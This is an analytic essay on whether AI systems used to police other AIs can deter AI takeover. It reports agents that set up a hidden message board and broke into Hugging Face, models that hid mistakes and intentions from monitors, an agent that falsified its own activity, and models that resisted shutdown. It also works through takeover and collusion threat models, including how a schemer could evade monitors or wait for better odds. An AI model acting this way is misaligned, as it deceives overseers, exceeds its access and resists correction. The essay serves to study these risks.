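# Using AI systems to police other AI systems: does AI-equipped enforcement answer the risk of AI takeover?

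## Why enforcement against AI systems may be weak, and the proposed answer

AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of the people who now control it. It has not happened, and people who work on AI disagree about how likely it is. The worry starts from misalignment, which means that an AI's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. Misalignment can arise by accident because developers shape a system's aims indirectly. They reward some outputs during training, penalise others, and hope that the system generalises as they meant. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to scolding a puppy that urinates in the living room. The puppy may learn to go outside, or it may learn that the bedroom is allowed.

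Most misaligned AI systems would do their work badly. The most worrying type is the schemer, which behaves well when observed so that it can gain power later. A schemer passes its tests, so testing alone may not find it. A rogue AI breaks laws or rules on its own initiative, rather than as a human criminal's tool.

It also matters whether "an AI" means a model or an instance. A model is one trained system, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. An instance is one running copy of a model. A single model may have millions of instances running at once, each with its own task and recent memory.

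Human societies rely on law, backed by police, courts and, as a last resort, armies, to restrain powerful actors whose aims they do not share. Some critics of the fear of AI takeover expect law to restrain AI systems too. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, would rather rely on law than on shared values. However, human institutions may be too slow, too few or too easily deceived to enforce the law against capable AI systems. The critics answer that the police will have AI too. An enforcer AI is an AI system that people use to detect, investigate, stop or punish wrongdoing by other AI systems.

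### What an AI offender does to each step of enforcement

Enforcement requires detecting an offence, attributing it to an offender, stopping it and punishing it. AI offenders make each of these four steps harder, and since the summer of 2026 there has been a record to check this claim against. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), two Georgetown University researchers who apply criminology to AI, coded 18 incidents from that year. They call the systems deviant rather than criminal because nothing in the record establishes criminal intent. They also warn that the sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

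Their largest case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was training and testing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools). In May, some of them began using an internal software repository as a message board, and from 26 May they reached the open internet through a flaw in the repository. An OpenAI team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but its warning drew no adequate response. From 10 to 12 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to several computing clusters. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's security software connected the signals and identified an attack, but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team.

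Detection failed here more because people weren't paying attention than because signals were missing. They had about six weeks to notice before the intrusion, which itself took two days. OpenAI reports that its current automated monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. This is the developer's own claim, made after the event, but earlier warning is the kind of gain that enforcer AIs are supposed to bring. Concealment is the harder problem. During the training of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, instances used the summaries they carried forward to later stretches of work to pass on instructions to hide mistakes. A monitor that covered a fifth of the samples caught this six weeks later. Lemieux and Abouzeid also cite an experiment in which researchers penalised bad intentions in a model's visible reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but stopped writing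 the intentions down.

Attribution was slow even with a known developer and full logs. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it said it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Arbel and colleagues think attribution will be much harder in ordinary cases. They imagine a household assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because one of these systems entered a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance named in the logs.

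Someone investigating a harmful act by an AI system must identify the human who should be held responsible. They must also find the AI, or group of AIs, whose goals produced the act, because punishing anyone else won't deter them. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does. Instances of the same model could resemble either pair, and nobody yet knows how to tell which.

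Stopping a human offender usually means detaining them. The nearest equivalent for software is shutting down the computers it runs on, which works only while the enforcers control all of them. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the repository service, which erased the agents' message board, but agents had set it up again by 8 July. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran later that month, an agent challenged for submitting malicious code edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. A more serious problem would be a model copying its own weights to machines outside its developer's reach, which did not happen in any of the 18 incidents. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) forecasts that once an AI can replicate and secure its own computing power, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect.

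Lawyers are most doubtful about punishment. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who say courts can count on most people not wanting to go to jail. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that AI agents have no bodies and leaves open whether anyone can punish them. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that AI agents do not value money or liberty by default, and that building them to do so could backfire, because an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the consequences of the 2026 incidents fell on the developer, its partners and the victims, and none fell on the offender.

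Arbel and colleagues disagree, and their argument is decent. An agent that pursues any goal changes its behaviour when the consequences of its options change, whether or not it can suffer. A penalty that takes away its money or computing power hinders nearly every goal it might have. They therefore propose a registered company, owned by identifiable people and run by AIs, so that there is always property to seize. This could work well on AIs that earn their money in the legal economy. But deleting one instance of a model may be a weak penalty if the other copies share its aims. They cite tests by Palisade Research, in which some models resisted shutdown more when they were told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but a shift in behaviour after one added line of prompt is weak evidence for that.

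### When a takeover attempt pays

Deterrence has a simple arithmetic. A would-be offender who weighs costs and benefits will hold back when

chance of punishment × size of punishment > gain from the offence.

A fraud that yields 100,000 dollars is unattractive if the fraudster faces a one-in-five chance of a penalty he would pay more than 500,000 dollars to avoid. Harsher sentences can compensate, up to a point, for catching few offenders. Blaming the wrong person for an offence weakens deterrence even if that person goes to prison, because the real offender is then less likely to be punished.

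Takeover breaks this arithmetic, because an offender who succeeds removes the punisher. A thief who gets away with the money still has to fear the police next year. An AI that has taken over the world has no police to fear, so the penalty counts only if the attempt fails. Let q be the chance of success, V the value of winning to the AI, L its loss on failure, and C the value to it of going on complying. The attempt pays when

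qV − (1 − q)L > C.

Rearranged, it pays when q is greater than (C + L) / (V + L).

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes the same considerations in words. He calls them an AI's ambition (V), its failure aversion (L) and its satisfaction with not going rogue (C). He adds inhibition, the AI's dislike of what it would have to do to go rogue, such as lying. The formula can account for this by lowering V. In his example, an employee considers hacking her company's payment system for 10 million dollars. She thinks she has a 50% chance of success, she would have to live on the run afterwards, and she may quite like her job.

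Suppose V is 100, L is 50 and C is 10, in whatever units measure the AI's preferences. The threshold is then 60/150, or 0.4. The table starts from a 0.6 chance of success and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row.

| Case | q | L | C | Value of attempt | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Penalty doubled | 0.6 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
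| Compliance worth twice as much | 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Chance of success halved | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | −5 | No |
| Near-certain success, penalty ten times as large | 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 70 | Yes |

With other numbers, doubling the penalty could be enough, but the result in the last row holds more generally. When success is nearly certain, the loss on failure hardly affects the attempt's expected value. At q = 0.95, the penalty would have to exceed 1,700, seventeen times the value of ruling the world, to deter the attempt. It is hard to think of anything people could do to a computer program that would be that bad for it. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI takeover mostly assume an AI in this position, one that could take over easily and by many routes. In his earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he notes that once the chance of success drops well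 below certainty, the cost of failure and the appeal of the peaceful alternative start to matter.

Enforcer AIs might raise L a little by making it more certain that somebody traces a failed attempt to the right system, but their main effect would be on q. They could search for software flaws before a rogue AI finds them, read every log, spot preparations early and cut off computing power within minutes. Carlsmith calls such measures option control because they shape what an AI can do, as distinct from motivation control, which shapes what it wants and so affects V and C.

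The formula assumes an AI that plans, cares about outcomes far enough ahead, and estimates its chances reasonably well. The agents of 2026 fell far short of that. They were trying to get benchmark tasks and find out how a scorer worked, and Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in the record that fits classical deterrence. Enforcement can still help against such systems. A lower q may deter an AI from trying if the AI believes its chances are poor, and it makes any attempt more likely to fail whatever the AI believes. An overconfident rogue AI could therefore try anyway and lose, possibly after doing a lot of damage.

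### AI to police AI, and what it takes for granted

The proposal predates the AI systems that now prompt it. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) argued that unassisted auditors, accountants, inspectors and police cannot ensure that AI-guided machines obey the law. They gave three reasons: the programs guiding these machines make many decisions on their own, reach them in ways nobody can follow, and keep changing after release, so a certificate issued at the start soon means little.

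Etzioni and Etzioni's main example is a bank accused of refusing loans to black applicants. The bank had told its supplier not to let the lending program use race or any stand-in for it, such as postcode. A court has to decide whether the programmers disobeyed or the program picked up the pattern from the data, and no expert witness can tell which from the code. Etzioni and Etzioni concluded that only AI programs could examine AI programs. They proposed "AI Guardians": monitors in self-driving cars, interrogators that find out whether a misuse of medical records was deliberate, auditors, and inspectors of security software.

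They had speeding cars and biased lending in mind. They considered a machine rebellion a remote possibility at most, and the argument for guardians does not depend on one. Parts of the idea are now ordinary. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI that helps identify tax evasion, and expects that AI agents may eventually decide for themselves which laws to enforce and against whom.

Carrying the proposal over from loan decisions to takeover puts much more weight on assumptions that Etzioni and Etzioni could make in passing. They wrote that the guardians "will need to become smarter" as other AI improves, and did not ask whether they would do so in time. They credited the guardians with "no motives or interests of their own", which is the very thing in dispute if guardians come out of the same kind of training as the systems they watch. On who guards the guardians they admitted that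 they had no new answer, and fell back on an off-switch for both. For AI-equipped enforcement to answer the risk of takeover, four premises have to hold:

1. The enforcers' AI is strong enough, and they have it in time.
2. It does not fail together with the offenders, for instance because both have the same flaw from the same training.
3. It does not side with the offenders against the people it serves.
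4. People can tell whether it works.

Disloyal enforcers would do more harm than weak ones. In the example above, suppose that working enforcers hold q at 0.3 and that useless ones let it return to 0.6. A rogue AI that does not know which kind it faces will find an attempt worthwhile if it thinks the chance that they are useless is above one in three. If the enforcers might instead join the rogue AI, and their help would raise q to 0.9, a chance above one in six is enough. A rogue AI that can find out which kind it faces can comply until the enforcers are weak or willing to help it, and people who cannot check their own enforcers would not know when that happened.

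## The case that AI-equipped police solve the problem

Optimists about enforcement agree that a rogue AI would face opponents equipped with AI, but they give different reasons why those opponents would fight it. Some expect developers to build AI systems that do what people want, and would give those systems to the police. Others think enforcer AIs could keep order without caring about people, as long as they stood to lose from disorder.

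### Peace without shared values

Robin Hanson's argument does not depend on the enforcers caring about anyone. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in another country. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals, but she can accept that their values differ from hers as long as they respect her savings. Hanson thinks robots would respect people's savings if they kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he says that to join such an arrangement, a robot needs only to know what behaviour to expect from others and to have a language people can translate.

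Hanson applied this argument to AI takeover in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He considers a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes everyone else's property and kills the owners or leaves them to starve. Any coalition that temporarily holds a majority of force could attempt this, with or without AI. Working adults could do it to retirees, for example. If altruism and moral scruples are what stop them, AIs are a reason to worry because they may have neither. Hanson replies that economists give most of the credit to legal punishment and social disapproval. Those who start a grab must also fear that it will make the next one easier, and that they will be its target.

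The fear of a later grab for power strengthens deterrence because it applies even to an offender who succeeds, whom ordinary punishment would not reach. For the AI in the earlier example, ruling the world is worth 100, complying is worth 10 and failing is worth −50. Suppose a winner has a chance r of losing everything to a later grab, and that this is as bad as failing the first time. The value of winning falls from 100 to 100 − 150r. If the AI has a 0.6 chance of initial success, the attempt becomes worse than complying once r exceeds 1/3. If that chance is 0.95, the threshold rises to about 0.58.

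This works only if someone is left to make the later grab. r could be close to zero for a single AI that has beaten everyone, or for a coalition of copies with identical aims. The AIs also have to look that far ahead. Many human revolutionaries evidently did not, and died in the revolutions they had started.

Hanson also offers a partial answer to the worry that people could not check their own enforcers. In economic terms, an enforcer AI is an agent, acting for owners who can't follow everything it does. It may use that freedom to benefit itself, and economists call what it gains an agency rent. Hanson expects AI agents to collect such rents and owners to limit them with incentives, as managers do with staff. He denies that the rents must grow as the agent becomes smarter than its owner, because the economic literature offers no support for that claim. But that literature covers people managing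 other people, not agents whose work their owners could not understand at all, so the lack of support is only weak evidence that rents won't grow.

Hanson's idea of success is also modest. He accepts that AIs may come to hold most of the wealth and that people may no longer be central to running civilisation. AIs could reach that position legally, by saving more and working better, so the police would have no crime to stop. Even if he is right at every step, the law protects people's lives and savings, not their control of the future. His argument therefore offers much less reassurance to someone who fears losing that control than to someone who fears a massacre.

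### A world with many competitors

For Hanson's threats to work, no AI can be far ahead of all the others. He expects lawful capitalism, in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best in each area have "many similarly able competitors". In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he gives reasons to expect that progress won't be very "lumpy", meaning that it will come in many small steps rather than a few large jumps. He points out that the most cited papers in every academic field account for a small fraction of its total citations, and that the performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. If AI develops in the same way, no developer will suddenly have a system that can defeat everyone else's.

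In that interview Hanson also estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks too long. His claim about lumps could still be right, because competitors can stay close together even when progress is fast. A better objection, drawn from his own account of human evolution, is that small improvements in ability can produce a very large gain in power. He thinks our ancestors were only modestly better than chimpanzees at watching, imitating and controlling their movements. These improvements took them past the threshold at which they could accumulate culture, and one species then took over the planet.

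An ordinary firm illustrates the argument from competition. If a cat-food company stopped making cat food so that it could stage a military coup and turn the world's resources into cat food, it would lose its customers to competitors that kept testing flavours and improving their advertising. If it attempted the coup anyway, it would face governments and police forces that specialise in preventing coups and start with far more resources. A misaligned AI firm would likewise face every other AI firm, as well as governments that have AI and an interest in keeping property safe. None of the participants has to be aligned, just as a company can produce cat food even though most of its employees work for pay.

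The commercial part of this argument is weaker than the part about policing. Competition takes years to wear down a firm that neglects its customers, and a coup may happen faster than that. The intrusion into Hugging Face took two days, too little time for any rival to win much business from OpenAI. The argument therefore rests mainly on the police, and for them the number of firms matters less than how much the firms' AI models differ. Critics point out that if the cat-food company, its rivals and the coup-prevention office all run on copies of one scheming model, those copies may act as one.

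Every firm gains if an AI coup fails, but each would prefer that another firm pay to stop it. Hanson plays down this problem because the worst failures he foresees are like military coups or managers stealing from shareholders, where most of the loss falls on the organisation that made the mistake. Developers and customers therefore have good reason to test their systems. Where outsiders could be hurt, he would extend liability and perhaps require insurance.

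Guive Assadi, another optimist, is less confident that the risk falls on those who create it. In a February 2026 podcast episode, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he recalled a comparison from the Virginia legislature's debate after the Nat Turner slave rebellion, which likened keeping slaves to keeping a tiger farm that profits the farmer but endangers the neighbours. He thinks a company that exploits AIs would likewise bear only part of the danger. Other parties would bear the rest, as Hugging Face did in 2026.

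### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefly made the optimists' case in a January 2024 interview with TIME. When the interviewer asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI, LeCun answered that "smarter, good AIs" would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people.

He expects the good AIs to be good because people will set their goals. He thinks the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. Humans evolved it because they live in hierarchical groups, while orangutans, which live alone, don't have it. He thinks nobody would build that drive into an AI or buy an AI that had it. He expects the good AIs to be smarter because he wants developers to publish their models, so that progress is as fast as possible and the "bad guys" stay behind.

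Both steps are open to doubt. Training can give a system aims that nobody chose, and an AI might seek control as a means to another end, without wanting to rule for its own sake. LeCun accepts that poor design could produce a bad AI, but assumes that the AI he sends to deal with it won't have the same flaw. Open publication helps the defenders, but anyone who can download the best model can catch up with its developer almost immediately. The defenders' advantage would have to come from somewhere else, such as more computing power.

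The interviewer also objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which they would not have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that police in the United States have a legal monopoly on force even though anyone can buy a gun and many citizens own extremely powerful weapons. The interviewer asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said he considered guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

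The gun comparison shows that a police force can function when many of the people it polices are armed. This works because no gun owner can defeat the state, and the state survives the murders it fails to prevent. Open-source AI would be similar if the worst thing a private AI could do were comparable to a shooting. But American police fail to prevent murders every week, and that failure rate would be far too high if a single successful AI attack could defeat the state.

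LeCun covers the loyalty of the good AIs in a sentence or two, but others make it an explicit condition. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has argued that AI systems which faithfully pursue their users' aims would by default have incentives to break the law. In *Law-Following AI 3*, he adds that lawless AI agents would make it harder for two leading nations to believe any promises they might make not to race each other to advanced AI and to share the profits. O'Keefe would therefore like AI systems to follow the law themselves.

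Police equipped with AI could enforce the law on other AI systems, as an alternative to building the law into each one. If developers have learned to make an AI do what its user wants, they can make one that does what a detective or a judge wants. Such an AI could examine another system's actions and infer its motives better than a human investigator could. AI suspects would also be easier to investigate than people, because the law could give them fewer rights and require designs that are open to inspection. If the law is instead built into each AI, an owner whose AI refuses to break it can replace that AI, just as someone can replace a chauffeur who refuses to speed.

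O'Keefe's side of the argument is also persuasive. An owner who profits from an AI's crimes has a strong incentive not to look closely at what it does, and an AI that serves its owner well will hide the evidence. Police and suspects would then keep improving their methods against each other indefinitely. But modern societies already live with this kind of contest, and aligned AI on both sides would not necessarily make it worse.

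The proposal to equip the police and courts with AI addresses crime in a world where somebody has already solved alignment. If alignment were unsolved, the police's AI might be no more obedient than the one they are chasing. Once it is solved, most of the remaining offenders are people who use obedient AI for bad purposes, and the only rogue AIs would come from developers who had a working alignment method and failed to use it. The argument is a good one if alignment is solved, but most people who fear takeover doubt that it will be.

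In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. He first compares it to Kim Jong Un, who has more than 50 nuclear bombs and whom Barak calls one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. Barak expected AI to reach roughly human level within two to four years, so his optimism doesn't depend on having decades to prepare.

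Barak thinks detection matters more than prevention. A former colleague of his used to say that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from a chatbot needs the safeguards to fail only once, but has to evade detection on every query. If each step of a plan carries an independent 5% chance of discovery, a 50-step plan has about an 8% chance of staying hidden to the end. The chances are not independent if a rogue AI has found an action the monitor never notices, because it can repeat that action 50 times at no extra risk.

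In replies to readers of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak imagines a world where some AIs are aligned and a fraction, which he hopes is very small, are not. He wants people to pay for the aligned ones to do safety work, with a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power always going to research, monitoring and repair. Monitoring an AI may cost more than running it. Unlike Hanson, who trusts firms to test their products because mistakes are expensive, Barak thinks markets will adapt too slowly. Aviation, for example, took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre to about a hundredth of its earlier level. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems comply reliably when an adversary supplies part of what they read, as his monitors would have to.

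### AIs with something to lose

In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Assadi proposes a different reason for AIs to be loyal to the rules. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. The paper argues that AIs with lasting goals should be free to refuse work, earn wages and own things, because they would then have their own reasons to protect property, including that of people who no longer did anything useful.

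Theft looks attractive to a much stronger party on a simple calculation. One early doubter of Hanson, who partly came round to his view, began with it in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. AIs would seem to gain by taking a person's property whenever

value of the property − cost of taking it > what the person would produce with it.

Once machines do all work better than people, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and the outcome depends on the cost of taking. Overcoming the owner may cost a powerful AI very little, but Assadi argues that the larger cost comes afterwards, when everyone else wonders whether they are next and stops working and investing.

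His example is Alaska, whose wealth is roughly a trillion dollars, excluding federal land. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a civil war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they leave them alone mainly because expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned grain. Industrial output fell by 80%, the harvest by 40%, and the population of the two largest cities by almost 60%, though confiscation didn't cause all of this decline, because there was also a civil war.

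In the Alaskan example, a trillion dollars shared among all other Americans is about 3,000 dollars each, less than they would lose from a slight drop in confidence that everyone else's property was secure. At the start of an AI economy, by contrast, people would own nearly everything and AIs nearly nothing, so AIs would then have the most to gain from seizing property and the least to lose. Assadi's argument relies on AIs being too limited at that stage to manage without people, and having savings by the time they can.

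An AI's own savings would have to be very large to deter it from attempting a takeover. In the running example, where ruling the world is worth 100, they would have to add more than 30 to the value of complying if the chance of success is 0.6, and more than 82 if it is 0.95. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on the fear of being next, which Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, spent much of his time testing.

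Assadi asked Filan to picture an economy with weak, middling and very capable AIs, in which people are weaker than any of them. If the capable AIs take everything from people because people are useless, the weak AIs will notice that they too will be useless one day. Filan suggested that the most capable AIs might never become obsolete and so have nothing to fear. Assadi answered that the others could go on strike, or demand higher wages for the risk. Filan then pointed out that the capable AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the vacant computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replied that a threatened AI could wreck its own computer first, but Filan doubted this, since owners of valuable computers can protect them. Assadi also argued that some simple jobs will always suit small, cheap AIs, but nothing prevents the victors from building new small AIs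 that own no property.

Filan also argued that if the strong spared the weak for fear of setting a bad example, people who expect more capable AIs should have stopped eating animals such as pigs, but few have. Assadi replied that animals don't respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never thought about eating animals this way, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. The comparison is imperfect because pigs never participated in a system of property, but it is one of the few real cases of a dominant group with this reason for restraint.

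Assadi acknowledges a limit to his argument. Secure property is what game theorists call a focal point, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect everyone else to, and AIs might move to a different one. A single AI could own everything, AIs that coordinate far better than people could recognise only one another's property, or AIs could exclude people simply for being people.

The danger of a single owner depends mainly on a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Assadi puts the chance of that at 5 to 10%, because he thinks the supply of chips and outside data would stay fixed during the loop and hold it back. He also argues that AIs would not coordinate perfectly, since even rational parties conceal their strength and can't always bind themselves to keep a promise. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door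 in it. Better organisation also doesn't always lead to theft. For example, Amazon coordinates on a scale that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it doesn't steal his cart.

When Europeans reached Tasmania around 1800, the people there had long been cut off from the mainland and had very little technology and no authorities to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that expropriation is more likely when a separate and much stronger society arrives suddenly. In his view, the ice cream seller is safe because he and Amazon began under the same law, and AIs should likewise develop within human institutions.

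A cruder scheme doesn't need the savings. A person has several AI guardians, which all dislike him and watch one another. If one acts against him, the others report it with proof. He rewards those who reported, punishes those who provably kept quiet and deletes the offender. The guardians behave as long as it is difficult and risky for them to agree on a joint betrayal. Whether a guardian does better by reporting than by keeping quiet depends on the details. In any case, the owner must be able to tell proof from forgery and must still be able to hand out rewards when the report arrives.

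### Loyal enforcers and self-interested ones

These arguments often appear together, as though each one added to the same case. They rely on different enforcers.

| Argument | Why the enforcers act | What it supplies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and later grabs (Hanson) | Fear for their own safety | A reason not to join the offenders | Many parties able to strike back |
| Competing firms | Business interest | Many opponents for any one rogue AI | Rivals with different aims; someone who pays for policing |
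| Good AI against bad (LeCun) | People set their goals | Strength, if the good side develops faster | Alignment; no flaw common to both sides |
| AI for police and courts | People set their goals | Better detection and investigation | Alignment, already solved |
| Permanent monitoring budget (Barak) | People set their goals and pay for the work | Strength in time | Monitors that resist attack and have few blind spots |
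| Property for AIs (Assadi) | Savings, and fear of being next | A reason not to join the offenders | Gradual progress; imperfect coordination among AIs |
| Guardians that report one another | Reward | A reason not to join the offenders; some checking | Costly collusion; an owner who can judge proof |

The arguments that depend on aligned enforcers can hold even with few competitors. If one developer is far ahead and its AI does what people want, the police are in a strong position. Hanson's and Assadi's arguments would fail in that case because they depend on many competitors. If it turned out that nobody could align advanced AI, LeCun's argument would fail, but Assadi's would still hold, provided that the misaligned AIs had different goals. None of the arguments gives a reason to expect that enforcers and offenders won't fail together, because the competitive arguments assume that the AIs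 differ and the others assume that the AIs work as intended.

The two approaches also recommend different policies. LeCun wants AI that serves people and has no ambitions of its own, so it would have no use for savings. Assadi wants AI that can turn down jobs, presumably including police work. He sees alignment as the first protection and property as the second. He expects the first advanced AIs to be easy to align, but later generations to drift away from what their makers intended. Their stake in the rules would then have to keep them following the rules. They would need to have acquired that stake before they drifted, so governments would have to grant property to AIs while AIs were still obedient and the policy seemed unnecessary.

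## The case that AI enforcers cannot be counted on

Pessimists about enforcement agree that humans would have AI systems to help them against a rogue AI, but doubt that those systems would fight for people. They often treat three different claims as one. Enforcers may share the offenders' wrong aims, because both are copies of one model or had similar training. Enforcers may have different wrong aims but still strike a bargain with the offenders. Or enforcers may keep order under a law that no longer covers people. A remedy for one problem can be useless against another. Using many different AI models as police, for instance, would help against shared aims, but not against a law that leaves people out.

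### Copies of one schemer

The cat-food company's coup fails because its rivals and the police have different goals. Critics reply that a future economy could contain thousands of firms but only a handful of AI models. If those models are schemers, the instances at the rival firm, the bank and the police station may all have the same goal.

The standard illustration is an AI that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Two instances of it have no conflict of interest, because neither prefers its own paperclips to the other's. An enforcer instance that catches an offender instance will let it continue without being bribed, since the enforcer gets what it wants when the offender succeeds. Threats don't help much, because an instance that cares only about paperclips will accept its own deletion if that makes the offender's plan more likely to work.

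Identical training isn't enough for this, however. Each instance's aim must also be about the world rather than about itself. If training produces models that want a high score on their own task, or want to keep running, then the instances' aims conflict, and an instance assigned to police the others could earn its reward by reporting them.

Defenders of the argument from competition answer that humans collude too. A clique can get into hiring positions at a technology company, hire only its own kind, and drain the company of money. The company can respond by identifying the members and keeping them out. The defenders expect this to work on AI models too, because schemers that coordinate only moderately well will scheme early and often.

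An AI that is bad at scheming will probably start early, and it is worth catching, but a competent schemer waits for better odds. In the running example, success is worth 100 to the AI, failure −50 and compliance 10. Suppose its chance of success is 0.45 this year and will be 0.6 next year. An attempt now is worth 17.5, which beats complying, but an attempt next year is worth 40. If being replaced before then would leave it with nothing, the AI should wait if it has at least a 44% chance of still being in use. Developers who replace their models every few months would therefore push schemers into weak, early attempts, while a model that a government has installed for a decade has time to wait.

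Excluding a model also requires a replacement. A company can fire a clique and hire other people, but a government that found its police, tax office and power grid all running on one scheming model would have to shut down much of the state to remove it. The replacement might also have been trained with the same methods.

Humans do collude, but that is a better argument against banning AI than for trusting AI police. Human conspiracies tend to break up because their members have separate interests. A prosecutor can offer a light sentence to the first member who confesses, which appeals to people who care what happens to them but would not sway an AI instance that cares only about making paperclips. Human conspirators also have to recruit members one at a time, whereas a popular model already has millions of instances at work. The answers given by defenders of AI enforcement would therefore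 deal with clumsy schemers and with instances that each care about themselves, but not with patient schemers whose instances share a goal for the world.

### A bargain between rivals

If police and suspects ran on models with different aims, the problem of shared aims would disappear, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) thinks people would still lose. In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different aims, plus humanity. He thinks the natural equilibrium, an arrangement that no single party gains by breaking, is that the twenty "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that people can't join because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell which promises it will keep.

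His next point applies this to something very like an enforcer. One AI, which secretly wants staples, designs microscopic machines, and another, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, and the checker will accept if it can verify the commitment. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between them.

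How much AIs gain by excluding people depends on what people would otherwise keep. If twenty AIs and humanity each held an equal share, excluding humanity would raise each AI's share from 1/21 to 1/20, an increase of only 5%. A small risk of losing a fight with people could outweigh that gain. But people now own nearly everything, and the optimists want human owners to keep what they have, so an AI that starts with almost nothing could gain a twentieth of the world by excluding people.

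Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally coordinate and merge into one system to defeat the checks that competition provides. The equilibrium among the twenty doesn't require a merger, just as countries can sign a treaty without becoming one country. But Hanson's doubt applies directly to Yudkowsky's further claim that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent even when people play them off against each other.

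It is also unclear why AIs would see one another as natural allies. A reader's comment on an essay by Carlsmith about Hanson's views compares AIs to smart people, who could defeat everyone else in a fight but have never allied to do it, because they don't think of themselves as a group and want different things. Lawyers could similarly conspire to write contracts that give them all their clients' money, but they settle for high fees. AIs would also start out working for particular owners, whereas humans never worked for horses before dominating them. A struggle for power might therefore have people and AIs on every side.

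These comparisons share a weakness. Lawyers couldn't defeat everyone else, and they would have a miserable life without farmers, doctors and builders. Smart people need others too, and they have friends and children who are not especially smart. AIs that could run the whole economy by themselves would not need people in this way.

One critic of Hanson tests the point about service with an imaginary island. European explorers reach Atlantis in 1500 and find an empire with the technology of ancient Greece. Cliffs surround the island, so no army can land without permission. The Atlanteans may use European tools, but their religion forbids them to understand how the tools work or to learn any foreign language. They bring in Europeans as slaves, servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs. By 1800, Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and do nearly all the management and research. The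 critic expects the Atlanteans to have lost control long before then.

The end of this story is the critic's guess, so it isn't evidence as a historical case would be. But it gives some reason to question Assadi's reading of Tasmania, which blames the catastrophe on the sudden arrival of a separate and stronger society. In Atlantis, the newcomers arrive gradually and live under local law from the start. Anyone who still expects the Atlanteans to lose power can't rely on a gradual transition to protect people from AI.

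For a bargain among misaligned AIs to succeed, they must trust one another's promises and be strong enough together to win, and no AI that knows about the plan may warn people. The last condition is hard to meet if some AIs are loyal. If each of the twenty has an independent 10% chance of being loyal to people, the chance that none is loyal is only 12%. One loyal AI could report the plot but couldn't defeat the other nineteen, though several loyal AIs might do better. A reader replying to an essay on alliances between AIs predicts that partially aligned AIs would form a coalition with humanity as its focal point, and that the misaligned ones might then form a coalition against it.

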